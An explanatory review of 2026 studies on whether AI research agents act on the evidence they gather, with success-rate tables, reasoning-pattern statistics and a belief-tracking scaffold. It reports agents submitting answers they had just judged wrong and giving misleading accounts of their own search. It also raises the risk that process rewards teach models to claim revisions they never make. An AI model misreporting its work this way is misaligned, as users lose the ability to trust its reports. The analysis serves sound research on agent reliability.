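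Automatically checking whether an experiment answers an open-ended question is much harder. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both final papers were bad, so the rejections don't show that it could tell good papers from bad ones. Beel and colleagues gave the AI Scientist's reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which had been accepted for publication. It rejected nine, and the one it accepted had been rejected by human reviewers.

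## Do AI research agents act on the evidence they gather?

AI research agents often act on the evidence they gather, but not reliably. In a study from April 2026, 68% of the records of agents' work contained at least one result that the agent never used, and in 71% the agent never revised a hypothesis. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, since a good scientist may also leave a result unused or have no need to revise a correct first guess. But some failures were much worse, such as when one agent wrote that its answer was wrong and then submitted it.

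### Right answers from a faulty process

A program can't check most experimental conclusions the way it can check a proof, so a user has to judge them partly by how the agent reached them.

Suppose an agent has to identify the metal in each of a batch of blue solutions, 90% of which contain copper. An agent that always answers "copper" is right 90% of the time without running a test. Another agent gets the same score by running a test that is right 90% of the time whatever the metal is. If only 30% of the next batch contains copper, the first agent's score falls to 30% and the second's stays at 90%. We would notice the fall if we had an answer key, but in research there isn't one, so only the record of the work would show that the first agent never tested anything.

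### More than 25,000 runs

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents worked as well as how they scored, using more than 25,000 runs in eight areas of science. In four areas, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure, such as running a simulation or operating a real atomic force microscope, and in a fifth it planned how to make a molecule. The other three required it to form and test hypotheses about something hidden: the structure of a molecule, the metal ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor network.

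In the ion task, for example, the agent could add reagents, measure acidity and hold a sample in a flame. A program used the chemistry of the mixture to calculate what the agent would observe. The sample was limited, so wasteful tests used up material the agent might need later.

The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or OpenAI's open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two scaffolds: ReAct, in which it writes a thought before each action, and a tool-calling scaffold, in which it sends commands in a fixed format. The table shows some of the success rates, with ReAct first and tool calling second.

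| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a model of a catalyst surface | 100 / 100 | 87 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Plan a simple synthesis | 85 / 88 | 75 / 85 | 5 / 78 |
| Work out a resistor network | 73 / 73 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 47 |
| Identify ions, 3 to 5 candidates | 60 / 56 | 6 / 6 | 16 / 16 |
| Identify ions, 15 or more candidates | 28 / 22 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
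| Identify a molecule, harder set | 39 / 23 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 7 |

### Labelling a record

To study the process, the researchers took 626 records from ReAct runs, in which the model has to write down its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps:

- **Hypothesis:** a claim about the answer that the agent could later revise.
- **Test:** an action that seeks new information.
- **Evidence:** what the environment returned.
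- **Judgement:** an interpretation of the evidence.
- **Commitment:** settling on an answer that the evidence doesn't fully support.

In a second pass, it drew links between the steps. A link can show, for instance, that a test produced some evidence or that a judgement contradicts a hypothesis. An update is a link from an old hypothesis to a revised one. A program then searched the links for patterns, such as evidence that isn't linked to any later step.

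In one record, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its proton NMR spectrum. The size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it.

1. *Hypothesis.* The molecule is an isopropyl ester, which has a branch with two identical methyl groups and therefore six matching hydrogens.
2. *Test.* Claude simulated the spectrum of this molecule.
3. *Evidence.* The simulation had a signal from six hydrogens at 1.46 parts per million. The real spectrum had one from three hydrogens at 1.43.
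4. *Judgement.* Claude wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
5. *Commitment.* Claude submitted the isopropyl ester, on the grounds that simulations can contain errors.

The agent should have updated its hypothesis after the fourth step. Simulation error is not a valid excuse because, although a simulation can misplace a signal, the number of hydrogens follows directly from the proposed structure.

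An agent's own account of its reasoning can mislead. In another record, Claude retrieved a list of 20 possible structures, including the right one, and wrote that it was looking through them. But the next molecule it tried was not on the list, since it has 16 carbon atoms and every molecule listed has 18.

### What the percentages mean

The table gives the percentage of records that contain each pattern.

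| Pattern | All (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (%) | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence never used | 68 | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Hypothesis never tested | 53 | 48 | 44 | 72 |
| No hypothesis revised in the whole record | 71 | 57 | 78 | 82 |
| Hypothesis revised after contrary evidence | 26 | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | – | 23 | 24 | 8 |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7 | 13 | 2 | 6 |

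A single unused result is enough for a record to count toward the 68%, so the figure does not show that agents ignored most of their evidence. If an agent gets 20 results and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one, 64% of its records will contain at least one unused result (1 − 0.95²⁰). Agents that gather more evidence have more chances to leave some unused, which may be why Claude, which called tools most often, did worst on this measure.

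An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and one following a known procedure may not need a hypothesis. The 26% is a share of all records, including those in which the agent never met contrary evidence. A better measure would be how often agents revised a hypothesis when the evidence contradicted it. This can't be calculated exactly from the table, but more of Claude's records contained a revision after contrary evidence than contained an unresolved contradiction.

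The 7% figure is more worrying. In the tasks about hidden structures, several independent tests are the obvious protection against a misleading result, yet agents ran them in at most 10% of the records in any group of tasks.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agents reason the same way regardless of task or model. Their figures only partly support this. Agents left evidence unused in 82% of records on procedural tasks but 60% on tasks that required hypotheses, so they seem to have been somewhat more careful where it mattered. Claude also revised hypotheses after contrary evidence about twice as often as GPT-4o. The exact rates are uncertain, because Claude's revision rate is 4% in the text of the paper's appendix but 41% in the table beside it.

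### How far to trust the labels

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled its own records as well as those of its competitors. Three experts reviewed its labels on 25 records and agreed with 95.7% of them, which is reassuring, although they were checking existing labels. Cohen's kappa between the experts, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067. Kappa is often low when nearly all the answers are the same, but when one expert thought a label was wrong, another seldom picked out the same one.

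A bigger concern is that the labeller may have missed links, and agreement about the links it drew can't show how many. It was told to omit a link if it was uncertain. It also read the records in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily have missed the link between a result and an agent's use of it 30 messages later. Most of the failures in the table consist of a missing link, so each link the labeller missed made an agent look worse.

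An agent may also use a result without mentioning it. A more direct test would be to change one result, let the agent continue, and see whether its answer changes.

Experts separately labelled 773 records from Claude and GPT-4o by hand, using a different set of labels. They found 1,465 cases of an agent repeating actions without using new information and 973 cases of wrong reasoning, so the problems are not just a product of the automatic labelling. But they also counted 1,433 attempts to check a result and only 276 places where a needed check was missing.

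The study has no human comparison group. People also test their ideas poorly in Wason's number game, and a chemistry student's notebook might well contain unused results and untested guesses. Without such notebooks to compare, we can't say how much worse the agents are than people.

It also includes none of the leading models of 2026. GPT-4o is from 2024, and the other two are from 2025. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the most successful in most cases, so the results are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026.

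### Is the model or the scaffold to blame?

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the failures to the models themselves and conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix them. They rely mainly on a statistical analysis in two stages. First, they gave each model questions about the knowledge and reasoning needed in each area, and estimated its ability from the answers. The chance of a correct answer was

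P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used these abilities, along with the task, the scaffold and the detail in the tool descriptions, to predict how often agents would succeed.

Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance in success that the analysis could explain. The area and difficulty of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

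But the share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much that factor varied. Both scaffolds were very simple and differed mainly in how the model had to write its commands. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test more elaborate scaffolds, so we can't infer from the small effect they found how much those would matter.

Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B never built a correct catalyst surface with ReAct and always did with tool calling. In 41% of its records, some responses broke the required format. The analysis assumed that a scaffold has the same effect on every model, so averaging would mostly hide an effect this specific to one model.

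In another experiment, the researchers started agents partway through an earlier run. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. On the ion and molecule tasks, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, with most of the work already done. Late steps from a failed run reduced success on these two tasks to 12% or less, so agents rarely recovered from the earlier run's mistakes. The researchers measured success but not the labelled patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the earlier steps changed how agents treated evidence.

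The researchers also calculated the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at a task. On the ion and molecule tasks, this fell below 5% within four to six attempts. That is roughly what we'd expect from an agent that succeeds half the time, since 0.5⁵ is about 3%. Anyone who needs an agent to be right every time can't use one like this without checking its results.

### Why agents might neglect evidence

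Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, trace the problem to how developers build and use these systems. Two of them also worked on the 25,000-run study and they rely on its results, so their paper is not independent support for it. They propose four causes:

- **Choice of problems.** Researchers who use AI favour questions that are easy to measure and have plenty of data.
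- **Missing failures.** Scientific papers rarely describe failed experiments, abandoned ideas or the practical knowledge that people pick up in a laboratory.
- **Training on preferences.** Developers train models to give answers that human raters like, which pushes the models towards familiar ideas.
- **Narrow tests.** Most benchmarks reward a single correct prediction and not a long investigation in which results change the next question.

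The second cause has the clearest connection to neglected evidence. Published papers usually present the hypothesis that survived, so a model trained on them gets few examples of scientists abandoning a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment by Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), in which a statistical model trained partly on unpublished failures outperformed experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. This shows that records of failure are useful, but not that they would teach a language model to revise its hypotheses.

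The third cause could matter because an agent needs an alternative before it can abandon a hypothesis. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models from four companies to propose hypotheses that extended about 100 recent papers. On a similarity scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, hypotheses for materials papers scored 0.64 between models from different companies and 0.72 between repeated answers from one model. Ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

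It isn't clear that training on preferences caused this. All the hypotheses had to extend the same paper, which limits how different they can be, and there were no human hypotheses for comparison. A better experiment would compare models before and after this training.

Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased too, but they think the fair comparison is between AI systems and science as a whole, which has peer review, replication and rivals who want to find mistakes. If different models tend to propose the same ideas, consulting a second model is a weak substitute for scrutiny by a rival scientist.

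### Training on simulations

One proposed remedy is to train models on simulated experiments. The right answer is already known in a simulation, so models can receive rewards much faster than they would from a real laboratory.

Rewarding only the final answer would also reward lucky guesses. This matters less if the problems are varied enough, because an agent that uses its evidence will be right more often than one that guesses. Ríos-García and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning process as well. But a model could then learn to write that it has revised its hypothesis without acting any differently.

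Bisht and colleagues also want AI systems to register each hypothesis publicly before testing it. An agent could do this automatically, and the register would preserve the failures that journals leave out. Registration would also make it harder to test many ideas and report only the one that appeared to work.

Their other main proposal is that agents keep an explicit record of what they believe and how strongly, and update it after every result. A context window stores the evidence, but nothing forces the model to reconsider its beliefs when new evidence arrives.

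### Keeping a record of beliefs

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, built and tested a scaffold of this kind, called EpiCompass.

1. After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and marks each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral.
2. The model gives each hypothesis a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.
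3. The scaffold lists what remains open, such as results that no hypothesis explains and conditions the agent hasn't varied.
4. When the agent wants to propose a hypothesis, the model generates four and chooses one that fits the evidence and opens a new direction.
5. When the agent first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole record. The agent can then revise the answer, run more experiments or submit it unchanged.

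The researchers compared EpiCompass with ReAct, using the same models and limits on experiments. In NewtonBench, the agent has to discover an altered law of physics. For example, it might choose two masses and the distance between them, measure the force, and work out the formula. In ActiveSciBench-Chem, it has to find what determines the speed of an enzyme reaction.

| Model | NewtonBench, ReAct (%) | NewtonBench, EpiCompass (%) | ActiveSciBench-Chem, ReAct (%) | ActiveSciBench-Chem, EpiCompass (%) |
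|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7 | 53.0 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5 | 72.1 | 69.1 | 85.2 |

The improvement from 87.7% to 90.1% is only two tasks out of 81, but most of the other improvements are substantial. Each comparison kept the model the same, so these improvements count against the claim that better scaffolds can't help.

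Yu and colleagues also checked 243 NewtonBench runs with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for specific errors. In 15.7% of runs with ReAct, the agent recognised evidence against a hypothesis but didn't revise the hypothesis, compared with 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data didn't support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues don't say who or what classified the runs.

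The 15.7% is far below the 71% of records without a revision in the earlier study, mainly because it covers only cases where the agent had noticed a conflict. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than the models in that study, but it is small, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Yu and colleagues also cite several studies, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents working on real research tasks overstated their conclusions and fixated on familiar assumptions.

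The record of beliefs accounted for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed the belief updates, Flash-Lite's score fell from 79.0% to 67.9% on the chemistry problems but only from 60.9% to 57.7% on NewtonBench. Removing the final check as well lowered the NewtonBench score to 54.6%, and removing the choice among four hypotheses lowered it to 47.8%. On NewtonBench, having several hypotheses to choose from may have helped more than tracking beliefs about them.

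Telling agents to try to refute their hypotheses was less reliable. Yu and colleagues tested an existing method called Popper, which runs tests designed to refute a hypothesis before the agent submits it. On the chemistry problems, it raised Flash-Lite's score from 64.2% to 75.3% but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 87.7% to 70.4%.

The measurements in both benchmarks in the table contain no random noise, which is an important way in which the benchmarks are easier than real laboratory work. Each hypothesis is also a formula, so a program can calculate whether it fits a result.
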